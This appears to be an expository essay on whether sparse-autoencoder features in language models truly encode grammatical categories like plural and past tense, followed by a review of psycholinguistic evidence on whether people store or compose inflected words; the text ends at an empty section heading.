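# Do Language Model Features Track Grammatical Categories or Only Resemble Them?

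## What a grammatical label on a model feature says

A large language model predicts text by turning each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers and transforming that list many times. Interpretability researchers study what information the numbers encode, and they often label parts of a model's internal activity with grammatical terms such as "plural noun" or "past tense". Grammarians gave these terms fairly exact meanings long before language models existed. The evidence that the labeled activity fits those meanings is often weaker than a reader would assume from the label.

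Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia-70M, a small open model with about 70 million parameters. They broke the model's list of numbers for each word into a few items from a large learned dictionary. An item in such a dictionary is a latent. One latent, number 108, is especially strong on "voters", "farmers", "owners", "managers" and "citizens". These are all plural nouns, and Solinsky and Pakhomov count 108 among the model's plural-noun latents. But the five words also all end in -s. They all refer to people, and they all take a plural verb ("voters are"). Four labels fit the examples equally well and come apart only on other words:

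| If the label is right, is the latent active on... | lamps | women | goes | teacher | you |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural noun | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| word ending in -s | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| word for people | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| word that takes a plural verb | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

"Women", "men" and "people" are also among the strongest words for latent 108, so spelling alone cannot explain what activates it. Nearly all the other words on its list refer to people or organisations. "Lamps" and "trucks" are among the top words for a different latent, 1173, whose strongest words mostly refer to inanimate objects and all end in -s. The strongest words for latent 365 tend to relate to art, learning and religion ("poems", "monks", "concerts"), but they also include "Music", which is singular, and "Davies", a surname that happens to end in -s. Solinsky and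 Pakhomov describe these latents as plural markers with different ranges of meaning, which seems a fair reading. The lists alone cannot confirm it, because they don't show whether latent 108 is weakly active on "lamps" or not active at all.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits a model's input text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary with 50,304 entries in Pythia-70M. Frequent words are usually single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes it through a series of layers, six in Pythia-70M. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward component processes each token's list separately, and the model adds both results to the list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Latent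 108 belongs to the embeddings, before any layer has acted, so its strength on "voters" is the same in every sentence. Latents in later layers can depend on context.

A single position in an activation rarely has one clear meaning. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, recall a case in which one position in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions that run across many positions at once, and a direction that they treat as carrying one piece of information is a feature. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few dictionary items. For an activation x it computes

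z = S(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b to keep the reconstruction loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder E has one row per latent and scores how well each latent matches the activation. S is the sparsity step. Solinsky and Pakhomov use TopK, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which S sets negative scores to zero and training penalises the use of many latents. The decoder D has one column per latent, and that column is the latent's direction. Dictionaries have more latents than the activations have numbers. For example, the SAE that Kim and colleagues examined has 16,384 latents for activations of 3,584 numbers. Typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's latents are active at once.

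A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let x = (2, 1.1, 0.8), and let the dictionary hold four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero and k is 2. The four scores are 2, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.36. The sparsity step keeps the 2 and the 1.36, so z = (2, 0, 0, 1.36), and the decoder returns

2·(1, 0, 0) + 1.36·(0, 0.8, 0.6) = (2, 1.088, 0.816).

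The loss is 0.012² + 0.016² = 0.0004. The first three latents together would have rebuilt x exactly, but that would have required a third active latent. Without a limit on active latents, an SAE could copy its input, giving a perfect but useless reconstruction. The limit favours directions that account for many activations with few active latents.

Nothing in this procedure refers to grammar, and a low loss is weak evidence that the latents mean anything. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with its initial random weights, and these explained about the same share of the variation in the activations as the SAEs for the trained model.

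### Where the labels come from

A new latent has only a number in a dictionary until somebody names it. The common method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect passages on which the latent is active (usually those where it is most active), and look for what they share. Brinkmann and colleagues did this by hand for Llama-3-8B. They first located latents that influenced their classifiers for grammatical categories such as number and tense, then read the activation patterns in several languages and identified latents for plural nouns and for the past tense.

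Most SAEs have too many latents to label by hand, so researchers give a language model passages that activate a latent, ask it for a short explanation, and use a language model again to score the result. Kim and colleagues assembled 20 passages for each of the 16,384 latents in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, along with explanations from three different models. In one of their tests, the scoring model is given an explanation and has to separate passages that activate the latent from passages that do not. The non-activating passages are drawn at random, which makes the test easier than it sounds. Distinguishing "plural noun" from "word ending in -s" would require passages where the deciding word is one like "women" or "goes", and a random draw has few of those.

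Three interpretability researchers then reviewed the explanations, and their results imply that 45 to 51% of the latents had a good one. These figures are rough because each expert judged only about a hundred latents by hand, and the classifier that extended their judgments to the rest had poor accuracy on the cases Kim and colleagues could check. The failure category "Missed Syntax", which covers explanations that overlook a shared word fragment or affix, is especially relevant here. The experts' totals for it were 70, 1,187 and 820, so it is still unclear how common the problem is. One expert remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

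Top examples also cannot show where a latent fails to respond, which is a deeper limitation. In the same SAE, one latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but never on "state", which had its own latent. Both latents' explanations matched their passages, and the gap became visible only when an expert read the two side by side. Likewise, a latent for plural nouns that did not respond to "children" would still be labeled "plural noun".

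Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on automatic interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The new passages seem to have been good matches, since human raters, who did not know which passages were which, found 79% of those that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. So most well-explained latents do respond to new cases, but about 6% fail to respond to at least half of them, and their explanations do not mention this. Tian and colleagues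 excluded the many latents that were too rare or too dependent on long context to test, so the 6% applies only to latents that were easier to test.

Probes and interventions are two other common tools. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "plural", from activations. If it succeeds on new words, the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but the model may not use that information. An intervention changes an activation or a latent while the model runs, for instance by adding a direction to the activation or setting the latent to zero. Researchers then check whether the output changes, say from "are" to "is".

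The two can also be hard to tell apart. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) subtracted the average activation for past-tense forms from the average for -ing forms, then added the result to the activation of a word like "jumped". They judged success by whether a probe now classified the word as an -ing form. That shows something about the geometry of the activations, but not what the model would have written next.

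### Inflected forms and the categories behind them

Li and Subramani explain the grammar with the words "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped". "Walk" and "walked" belong to one lexeme, the word that a dictionary would list as "walk". "Walked" and "jumped" belong to different lexemes but share a grammatical category, past tense. Inflection produces such forms of a lexeme. It is regular in "walked", since English adds -ed to thousands of verbs, and irregular in "sang" and "men". In suppletion, the extreme case, the forms have nothing in common: "go" has the past tense "went", and German "gut" (good) has the comparative "besser". "Went" is as much a past tense as "walked", so a latent correctly labeled "past tense" should respond to both in the same way, while a latent that tracks the letters -ed will not.

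Inflection also reuses forms. In syncretism one surface form does several grammatical jobs for the same lexeme. English "walked" is both a past tense ("she walked") and a participle ("she has walked"), and "sheep" is both singular and plural. German articles take this much further, as Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, set out for the singular forms of "the":

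| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German singular definite article has six forms for twelve combinations of gender and case, and only "den" belongs to a single combination. "Der" marks a masculine subject, but it is also the feminine dative and genitive. Suppose the top passages for a latent all contain phrases like "der Hund" (the dog) as the subject of the sentence. The labels "nominative masculine" and "the word der" would fit these passages equally well. Testing the latent on "der Frau" (the woman, in the dative or genitive) can separate the two labels, because the article is the same but the gender and case differ. Drechsel and colleagues chose the articles because of this overlap, to see whether models rely on gender and case or on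 memorised associations between words and contexts.

Some forms also express two categories at once. French "il" (he) is masculine and singular, and no part of it marks one without the other. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the sets of latents important for "masculine" and for "singular" shared 40.6% of their members, against an average of 13.9% over all pairs of categories. A latent in both sets could be labeled "masculine" or "singular", and examples built on "il" could not show which label is correct.

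Homographs are different words with the same spelling. German "sein" is both the verb "to be" and the word for "his". English "houses" is a plural noun in "the city houses are small" and a singular verb in "she houses ten guests". English uses -s for the plural on nouns and for the singular on present-tense verbs, so a latent that followed only the ending would be active on both plural nouns and singular verbs. An embedding latent such as 108 or 1173 cannot distinguish the two uses of "houses", because the token has the same embedding in both sentences. Only later layers, which have access to the neighbouring words, could distinguish them.

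### What the tokenizer does to a suffix

Linguists would analyse "goes" as "go" plus a suffix. Pythia's tokenizer has "go" as entry 564 and "goes" as entry 4,566, and these numbers don't reflect any relation between the words. "Grab" and "grabs" are also separate entries. The vocabulary includes a bare "s", but Solinsky and Pakhomov note that the model rarely produces it. Less common verbs can be split somewhere other than between the stem and the suffix. For example, "uphold" is one token, but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds".

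Many regular forms, then, look just like suppletive ones at the point of input. Nothing about entry 4,566 links it to entry 564, so the model has to learn any relation between them from the contexts in which the two tokens appear. This makes a shared latent more interesting, since "lamps" and "trucks" began training as unrelated entries with random embeddings, and anything systematic they now share came from the text. But tokens are also an odd unit to assign a grammatical category to. The strongest tokens for latent 1173 include "-istors", a fragment from the end of words like "resistors", which is plural in some sense but is not a noun.

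Like Pythia's, the tokenizers of other models often miss the boundaries between stems and affixes. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) compared tokenizers' cuts with these boundaries, so that "book" plus "s" counts as correct and "boo" plus "ks" does not. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 3's tokenizer scored 0.45 for finding the true boundaries and 0.12 for precision, which falls when a tokenizer makes extra cuts. Gemma 3's scored 0.35 and 0.12. The test left out irregular forms such as "men", which have no clean boundary, so even these low scores cover only words with clear boundaries. A closer match does not seem to help models much either. It accounted for under 3% of the variation in their performance, and the correlation was slightly negative, so models evidently manage without suffixes as units of input.

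When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, researchers have to choose which token represents the word, and they choose differently. Li and Subramani read the activation at the last token. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, who compared latents with categories such as noun and verb in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), read it at the first. Pythia's tokenizer, for example, splits "upholds" into "up" and "holds", and "holds" is itself a singular verb form. A model that processes text from left to right has not reached "holds" when it processes "up", so the activation at "up" can hardly mark a singular verb, except as a guess. Solinsky and Pakhomov avoided this problem by measuring number only on words whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. They found 367 such pairs of verb forms and 1,700 pairs of nouns, which is a good sample, though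 it favours common words.

### Why a wrong label matters

A latent labeled "plural noun" might track the grammatical category or only the cues that usually accompany it, such as a final -s or a following plural verb. Cases where the category and these cues don't coincide can show which one the latent tracks. Irregular forms, syncretism, homographs and tokenization all produce such cases. A researcher who uses the label may mean anything from a loose resemblance to the category to a claim that the model uses the latent to carry out number agreement, and readers tend to assume the stronger claim.

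A label can mislead someone who uses it to predict a model's behavior in cases that the examples didn't cover. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a latent for harmful requests. Studying the latent can reveal how the model handles harmful requests in general if it is active on all of them, but if it is active on only an arbitrary subset, the study covers only that subset, and a reader can't tell this from the label.

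Editing a latent can also mislead, because the latent may have the effect its label describes even if the model doesn't normally use it for that purpose. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent in Pythia-70M that reliably pushed the model towards plural verbs when they set it by hand, so "plural verb" would have been a natural label. But in phrases like "the dogs that the woman sees", where the next verb should agree with "dogs", the model did not use this latent for that agreement. The latent's normal strength followed the nearer noun, "woman". Anyone who switched it off to study how the model matches "dogs" with "are" would have been studying the wrong latent.

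## Whether people store inflected words or compose them

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have worked for about fifty years on a question much like the one about latent 108. Someone who reads "dogs" understands it as a plural, but they could either keep the whole word in memory (storage) or work it out from "dog" and -s each time (composition). Experimenters can't list the entries in a person's memory, so they mostly rely on differences of a few hundredths of a second in how fast people recognise words. But quite different mechanisms predict the same differences.

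Researchers agree that people memorise some expressions and compose others. Ullman, Bulut and Walenski (2024), in *Hijacking limitations of working memory load to test for composition in language*, point out that a speaker must have memorised which animal "dog" refers to, but can't have memorised a sentence that nobody has said before. An inflected word like "walked" could be either memorised or composed, because it is both common and regular.

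### Four accounts of "walked"

On the full-storage view, every word form a person knows has its own entry in memory, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" are three entries. Embick, Creemers and Goodwin Davies, in *Morphology and the mental lexicon*, call this position Full Listing. In its simplest version, the time a reader takes to recognise "walked" depends on how often they have met "walked", and how often they have met the verb's other forms has no effect.

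Taft and Forster proposed nearly the opposite in 1975, for words with prefixes. In their account, a reader strips off the prefix, looks up the stem, and then tries to recombine the two to understand the word (summarised in Lupker and Spinelli, 2023, *An Examination of Models of Reading Multi-morphemic and Pseudo Multi-morphemic Words*). Later versions made the first step automatic and applied the idea to suffixes. Under this view, called obligatory decomposition, readers can recognise "walked" only through "walk", so recognition should be fast when the stem is common, counting all its forms.

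Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997), in *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, model word recognition as a race between two routes. One route looks up the whole form while the other breaks it into parts, and the faster route determines the response time. People should usually recognize a common form as a whole and a rare form of a common word through its parts.

The linguist Joan Bybee holds that people store regular forms too, and that no separate mechanism builds them. Bybee (1999) ties regularity to the number of different words that follow a pattern. In her model, as Alegre and Gordon describe it in *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections* (1999), "started" is linked to "starting" through the shared "start", and to "walked" through the shared -ed. The suffix has no entry of its own. A frequent form has an entry strong enough for the reader to recognise it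 directly, while a rare form has a weak entry and depends on its links to related words. So Bybee's model, like the race model, makes a form's own frequency matter only when the form is fairly common.

### The reasoning behind frequency effects

Surface frequency is how often one inflected form occurs, and base frequency is how often all forms of its lexeme occur combined. (Alegre and Gordon call base frequency cluster frequency, and the Dutch researchers call it lexeme frequency.) People recognise common words faster than rare ones. The usual explanation is that each encounter with a word strengthens whichever memory entry the reader used. If so, the count that best predicts response times should show which entry people have been using. If surface frequency predicts how fast people recognise "shoes", they probably have an entry for "shoes". If base frequency predicts it, they probably go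 through "shoe".

Testing this requires words that match on one frequency and differ on the other, and Alegre and Gordon's word lists contain good examples. "Shoes" and "uncles" both have a base frequency (singular and plural combined) of 58 per million words, but the plural "shoes" occurs 44 times per million and "uncles" only 3 times, because people usually write about shoes in the plural and uncles in the singular. "Captains" and "funerals" both occur once per million, but their base frequencies are 99 and 31.

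| | "Shoes" against "uncles" | "Captains" against "funerals" |
|---|---|---|
| Full storage | "shoes" faster | no difference |
| Obligatory decomposition | no difference | "captains" faster |
| Race between routes | "shoes" faster | "captains" faster |
| Bybee's network | "shoes" faster | "captains" faster |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two routes race, and that the whole-form route takes 660 − 80·log₁₀(f) milliseconds for a form with surface frequency f, while the decomposing route takes 600 ms for any plural with a base frequency of 58. The whole-form route finishes first for "shoes", at 529 ms. It would take 622 ms for "uncles", so the decomposing route finishes first, at 600 ms. The routes tie at a surface frequency of about 5.6. Rarer forms all take 600 ms, and above the tie, more frequent forms are faster. If decomposition took 640 ms, the tie would move down to 1.8 and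 many more forms would show an effect of surface frequency. If a more common stem made decomposition faster, the tie would move up. Actual times vary from trial to trial, so a plot of response time against surface frequency should bend gradually around the tie.

### Regular forms in English

The early experiments disagreed, partly because of how researchers chose the words. Taft found in 1979 that people were faster on regular forms with a high surface frequency, but Alegre and Gordon noticed that 9 of the 20 low-frequency items were verbs made from nouns, such as "classed" and "sized", so much of their supposed base frequency came from the nouns. In 1990 Prasada, Pinker and Snyder showed people a verb, asked for its past tense, and got the opposite result. "Jump" and "boil" are about equally common, and "jumped" is much more common than "boiled", yet people were equally fast on both members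 of such regular pairs. They did produce common irregular past tenses faster than rare ones. But the participants had just read the stem, so they could easily answer by adding -ed to it, even if they had "jumped" in memory.

Alegre and Gordon instead used lexical decision, in which participants press one of two keys to indicate whether a string of letters is a word. They ran five experiments, each with 26 to 31 students. In each experiment, they kept base frequency almost constant and let surface frequency vary. They used regression to separate the effect of surface frequency from that of word length, which added about 10 ms per letter to response times.

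| Words | Base frequency | Surface frequency | Change in response time for a tenfold rise in surface frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 regular forms | 99–122 | 0–101 | −8 ms |
| 68 regular forms | 49–60 | 0–44 | −32 ms |
| 50 regular forms | 49–60 | 0–6 | +6 ms |
| 50 adjectives | none | 0–6 | −57 ms |
| 94 regular forms | 25–31 | 0–24 | −23 ms |
| 94 adjectives | none | 0–24 | −92 ms |

On the figures for the second list, people should recognise "shoes" about 34 ms faster than "uncles", not counting the difference in length. But when Alegre and Gordon split that list at the median, the whole effect came from the more common half, where a tenfold rise in frequency sped up recognition by 44 ms. Words that occurred 0 to 6 times per million showed no effect. They then tested that range on its own, with new participants, and again found no effect. This is probably not because such low counts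 are too unreliable to predict anything, since surface frequency still predicted how fast people recognised adjectives like "candid" and "nimble", which have no inflected forms and equally low counts. Alegre and Gordon concluded that people have whole-word entries for regular forms that occur more than about 6 times per million and have to compose the rest.

The threshold of six is inexact because it was the median of one word list. The absence of an effect for the rare forms is also somewhat uncertain. When calculated over words instead of participants, the slope for these forms was +8 ms with a standard error of 23 ms, so a real effect of −32 ms would still fall within the margin of error. The contrast with adjectives is more certain, and the error rates support it. Participants correctly accepted 96% of the rare inflected forms but only 79% of the equally rare adjectives. "Jumps" occurs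 only once per million words, but every student knows its stem, "jump", whereas "abstruse" is rare in any form.

Responses were also faster for words with a higher base frequency. For words with surface frequencies up to 24, the average response took 563 ms when the base frequency was around 100, 603 ms when it was around 50 and 626 ms when it was around 25. These averages come from experiments with different words and participants, so they are weaker evidence than the slopes within each experiment, but the differences are large. Neither full storage alone nor decomposition alone predicts that both frequencies affect response times.

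Choosing between the race and Bybee's network is harder, because the data raise problems for both. Bybee's network, unlike the race, predicts that a form's own frequency should matter less for verbs than for nouns, because a regular English verb has four related forms and a noun has only two. Alegre and Gordon found no such difference. In a race, if a more common stem speeds up decomposition, surface frequency should matter more as base frequency falls. Over the range that three of the experiments shared, the slopes were −11, −31 and −21 ms for base frequencies of about 100, 50 and 25, which is not a steady trend. Alegre and Gordon made this comparison to test a different model, in which the two frequencies compete, and they caution that they hadn't designed the experiments for it.

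### Plurals in Dutch

Some nouns are used more often in the singular and others in the plural. "Nose" is more common than "noses", for example, but "eyes" is more common than "eye". In 42 million words of Dutch, the singular "laars" (boot) appears 183 times and the plural "laarzen" 861 times. Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder based their lexical decision experiments on this difference. They crossed the noun's dominant form (singular or plural) with the form shown on the screen and with high or low base frequency.

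Readers recognised plurals faster when the plural was the dominant form. This shouldn't happen if people always compose plurals, since the stem and suffix are the same whichever form is dominant. Singulars took about equally long in both cases, and readers recognised both singulars and plurals faster when base frequency was high. Baayen and colleagues fitted this pattern with a mathematical race model that had essentially only one adjustable number, the speed of the decomposing route.

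A third experiment compared nouns with verbs and found a solid effect of surface frequency for nouns but none for verbs. Baayen and colleagues attribute the difference to the Dutch suffix -en, which marks plural nouns but is more often a verb ending. A reader who takes a noun plural apart must first work out which -en it is, and storing the plural avoids this delay. In the invented example above, the delay would raise 600 ms to 640. The result would also fit Bybee's theory, because Dutch verbs have more forms than Dutch nouns. The experiment therefore supports both theories, even though they disagree about whether decomposition happens at all.

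English plurals at first seemed to differ from Dutch ones. According to *The processing of singular and plural nouns in French and English* (New, Brysbaert and colleagues, 2004), base frequency influenced response times in Dutch, but in an earlier English study only the surface frequency of the form on the screen did. *The processing of singular and plural nouns in English, French, and Dutch* returned to the question with very large sets of response times. In all three languages, both frequencies affected response times to plurals above a frequency threshold, and only base frequency did below it. The threshold differed between languages, so readers seem to decompose more plurals in French than in Dutch, and the fewest in English. The threshold idea has held up well, but any particular value, including Alegre and Gordon's 6 per million, probably applies to only one language and one set of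 words.

### What frequency effects cannot separate

The singulars in these studies weaken the inference from base-frequency effects to decomposition. "Laars" has no suffix to remove, yet singulars in the large datasets showed an effect of base frequency and none of surface frequency, so encounters with "laarzen" evidently speed recognition of "laars" too. A base-frequency effect shows that related forms share something in memory, but not that the reader has taken apart the word on the screen. Links between whole-word entries for related forms would also produce the effect, as would familiarity with boots themselves. Simulations have reproduced the Dutch pattern in a single neural network with no second route, as long as its training words included verbs ending in -en.

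Surface frequency is an imperfect sign of storage for a similar reason. Burani, Salmaso and Caramazza compared Italian forms of the same verb, such as "sentire" and "sentivi", so base frequency was equal, and people were faster on the more frequent form. Alegre and Gordon object that the endings differ in frequency too. In English, "cleaned" is more common than "cleans", but past-tense -ed is also more common than verbal -s. A reader who composes both forms might be quicker at attaching -ed. The last step of Taft and Forster's proposal could also produce a surface-frequency effect. If practice makes people faster at joining a particular stem to a particular ending, a frequent combination will be fast even though memory holds only the two parts and a strengthened connection between them. Whether that connection counts as "storage" is partly a matter of definition.

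The direction of the effect can also depend on the task. Baayen, Levelt and colleagues, in *Paradigmatic structure in speech production*, asked 32 Dutch students to name drawings of one object or of two identical objects, using 64 nouns. If people store common plurals and can fetch them quickly, they should have named boots faster than a typical plural. They were slower. For nouns with low base frequency, plurals took 692 ms on average when the plural was the dominant form and 678 ms when the singular was. The singulars were slower as well, at 678 against 636 ms. The later analysis replaced the two-way split by a measure of how evenly a noun's uses divide between its forms, the entropy

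H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the singular and the plural. H is 1 for an even split and 0.67 for "laars". Plural-dominant nouns tend to have more even splits, and higher entropy went with slower naming of both forms. Once the analysis included entropy, dominance no longer added anything. The speakers were clearly sensitive to how often each form occurs. But this sensitivity made a common plural slower to say, which a simple store of ready-made plurals would not predict.

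Ullman and colleagues warn that people don't necessarily compose a word just because its surface frequency has no effect. In Ellis and Schmidt's *Rules or Associations in the Acquisition of Morphology?*, adults learning an invented language showed frequency effects for both regular and irregular forms early on. Fluent speakers may show none for regular forms because years of practice have made them fast at even the rarer ones.

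### "Corner" and "corn"

Masked priming gets at decomposition without relying on frequency counts. The experimenter flashes a word, the prime, too briefly for most people to notice it, and then shows a target for lexical decision. If people respond faster than they do after an unrelated prime, something about the prime has helped. Rastle, Davis and New (2004), in *The broth in my brother's brothel*, compared three kinds of prime:

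| Prime and target | Is the prime built from the target? | Do the leftover letters spell a suffix? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cleaner", "clean" | yes | yes | faster |
| "corner", "corn" | no | yes | faster, by nearly as much |
| "brothel", "broth" | no | no | little or no change |

People recognize "corn" more easily after "corner" flashes on a screen too briefly for them to see it, but "brothel" doesn't help them recognize "broth" in the same way. Shared letters can't explain the difference, because both longer words contain the whole shorter word. Shared meaning shouldn't explain it either, because a corner has nothing to do with corn. However, -er is a suffix in other words, though not in "corner", while -el isn't a suffix. Some early step in reading apparently responds to letters that look like a suffix, before meaning can correct it. When "corner" stays on the screen long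 enough for people to see it, it no longer helps them recognize "corn".

This process looks like suffix recognition on words like "cleaner" and "walker". Only a word like "corner", where the "er" is not a suffix, shows that the process follows spelling. "Davies" similarly raised the suspicion that latent 365 follows spelling.

The result is weaker evidence about storage. Readers must have an entry for "corner", since its meaning can't be worked out from "corn" and -er, yet they still seem to segment it. So evidence that people segment a word doesn't show that they lack an entry for the whole word. They may not literally split the word, either. Lupker and Spinelli note that invented words such as "brothap" do speed up recognition of "broth", which suggests that "brothel" doesn't because it is a real word and competes with "broth". In the models they review, "corner" competes with "corn" in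 the same way, but activity in an entry for -er weakens the competition.

Researchers still dispute how similarly people process "corner" and "cleaner". A 2008 review by Rastle and Davis found almost no evidence of a difference when the prime lasted less than 60 ms, but several later experiments found that true relatives helped more. Critics argued that some supposedly unrelated pairs, such as "archer" and "arch", do share some meaning. Beyersmann and colleagues controlled meaning more carefully in a 2016 experiment and still found the same pattern. Lupker and Spinelli replicated the original result with the original words, but when they switched to a more sensitive procedure that flashes the target briefly before the prime, true and false suffixes had clearly different effects. They think no current model explains this easily, though one with a separate entry for the suffix comes closest.

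The -er in "cleaner" makes a new word from an old one, so it isn't inflection. Irregular verbs are especially useful for studying inflected forms. Crepaldi and coworkers found that seeing "fell" helps people recognize "fall" faster, more than seeing the similar-looking "full" does. "Fell" has no ending to strip off, so people must connect some inflected forms with their stems without spotting a suffix.

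### Brain responses to "cried" and "flied"

Researchers can use brain recordings to compare a regular form with both a stored word and a sentence fragment. When an unexpected sound interrupts a run of repeated ones, the brain produces a response called the mismatch negativity, even in people who aren't paying attention. Earlier work found that this response is larger for a real word than for a made-up one, presumably because the real word is stored in memory. But it is larger for an ungrammatical sequence of words than for a grammatical one.

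*Past tense in the brain's time* used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, to test whether people store regular past tenses or compose them. Among simple words, "hide" produced a larger response than the invented "smide", as expected. If people store "cried" as they store "hide", it should also produce a larger response than "flied", which few people have in memory. Instead, "flied" produced the larger response, as an ungrammatical sequence would, and the researchers concluded that people build "cried" from a stem and an affix.

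This is good evidence that the brain doesn't treat "cried" just like a simple word, but weaker evidence that "cried" has no stored entry. "Flied" also differs from "smide" because English speakers know that the right form is "flew", and a clash with a stored "flew" might itself enlarge the response.

### Holding "walked" in mind

Ullman and colleagues looked for a direct test of composition. People can hold only a few items in working memory, perhaps three to five. If they hold "walked" as two items, "walk" and -ed, but "dug" as one, a string of regular past tenses should overload working memory sooner than a string of irregular ones.

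Forty-six native English speakers read words one at a time and, after each, said aloud the word from two positions earlier. For example, a participant shown "walked", "died", "snoozes" and "flail" says "walked" after "snoozes" and "died" after "flail". The test words were 64 regular and 64 irregular past tenses, paired for frequency and, as far as possible, for sound structure. Participants also read other verb forms, such as bare stems and forms ending in -s and -ing, so that they couldn't just remember stems and add -ed to everything.

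| | With regular past tenses | With irregular past tenses |
|---|---|---|
| Past tenses recalled correctly | 64% | 72% |
| Other words in the same lists recalled correctly | 62% | 65% |
| Bare stem said instead ("walk", "dig") | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Stem with wrong ending ("walking", "digs") | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Extra ending added ("walkeded", "dugged") | 0% | 0.6% |

The second row is a check, because its words were identical in both lists. People remembered them less well when the list also contained regular past tenses, as expected if regular forms take up more room in memory. The regular verbs were not harder in general. When participants did the same task with bare stems, they recalled 90% of the regular verbs and 87% of the irregular ones.

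The errors are more informative than the overall scores. Someone who says "walking" for "walked" has kept the stem and lost track of the ending. "Told" contains the sound of "toll", much as "walked" contains "walk", but slips like "toll" for "told" made up only 0.72% of responses to such irregular verbs. This counts against the objection that people stop reading once they have found a real word. Bybee's network might still explain the errors. "Walked" has more in common with "walking" than "dug" has with "digging", so a person who stores all these forms whole could slip more easily between the regular ones. The main comparison of accuracy adjusted for many differences in sound and spelling, but the comparisons of error types were simple tests of the rates.

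Even on the authors' reading, the task doesn't show that people always compose regular forms. The difference held only for regular verbs that don't rhyme with irregular ones. A speaker who has stored "glided" is less likely to say "glode" by analogy with "rode". Among the verbs that showed the difference, men showed it at all frequencies, but women showed it only for the less frequent forms. These last results are tentative because they come from exploratory analyses of 27 men and 19 women.

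### What is still in dispute

Researchers agree that speakers memorise something about irregular forms, since nothing about "go" predicts "went". Most would also accept that the frequency of an inflected form and the frequency of its stem can both affect recognition, and that readers register a likely suffix very early. They disagree about whether common regular forms are stored too, and about whether people use two procedures or a single network that behaves like two. Words-and-rules theory, associated with Steven Pinker, assigns regular forms to a rule and irregular ones to memory. Its strict version, in which no regular forms are stored, fits poorly with the frequency effects found in English and Dutch, but a looser version that allows some storage is compatible with them.

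Embick and colleagues argue that part of the dispute comes from treating storage and composition as a single choice. To produce "played", a speaker combines the verb PLAY with an abstract feature, past, and then gives that feature a form, -ed. Accounts of "gave" differ in which of these two steps they keep. Pinker and Ullman keep neither, so "gave" sits in memory as a complete past tense. On a second account, the speaker combines GIVE with past every time and then retrieves "gave" as the stored form for the pair, so the same word involves both composition and storage. On a third, the speaker combines them and a sound rule changes the vowel of "give". An experiment in which "gave" speeds up responses to "give" fits both the second and third accounts, because in both the two forms share GIVE.

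Some researchers doubt that anything like the feature "past" exists in the mind. They attribute the priming between "played" and "play" to the words' overlap in sound and meaning. Embick and colleagues reply with sentences like "If Mary left tomorrow", where the past-tense form doesn't refer to the past. "Talked", "sang" and "went" could all replace "left" there. They don't share an ending, and they don't have a past meaning in that sentence, so they are grouped by where the grammar allows them. Lexical decision can hardly test for a category of that kind because it presents single words rather than sentences.

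## Whether new forms come from rules or from similar words

Knowing which inflected words people store doesn't tell us how they inflect a word they have never met. A speaker can remember "walked" and still have a rule that adds -ed to any verb, but need it only for new or rare verbs. A neural network can produce "walked" without a rule or a separate entry for the word, using only a large set of connection strengths that together turn "walk" into "walked".

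A rule, as linguists use the term in this debate, refers to categories. The past-tense rule adds -ed to any verb, whatever the verb sounds like or means. Analogy works from similar words, so "plip" becomes "plipped" because "flip" and "clip" become "flipped" and "clipped". A system that follows the rule must have something that stands for "verb", while a system that works by analogy could produce the same forms without it.

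### What an invented word can show

In 1958 Jean Berko introduced the wug test, now named after one of its invented words. A child sees a picture of a man who is "ricking" and has to complete the sentence "Yesterday he ...". Children usually answer "ricked". According to McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, researchers took such answers and errors like "goed" as signs of a rule, since no child would have heard either form.

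The test rules out simple recall but not analogy, because "rick" rhymes with "kick", "lick" and "pick", which all take -ed. Only invented words for which the two accounts make different predictions can separate them. "Spling" is a better test than "rick", since the rule gives "splinged" while analogy with "fling" and "cling" suggests "splung". A word like "ploamph" would also work, because it resembles hardly any known verb. That leaves little basis for analogy, but a rule should apply as easily as it does to other verbs.

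### One network for every verb

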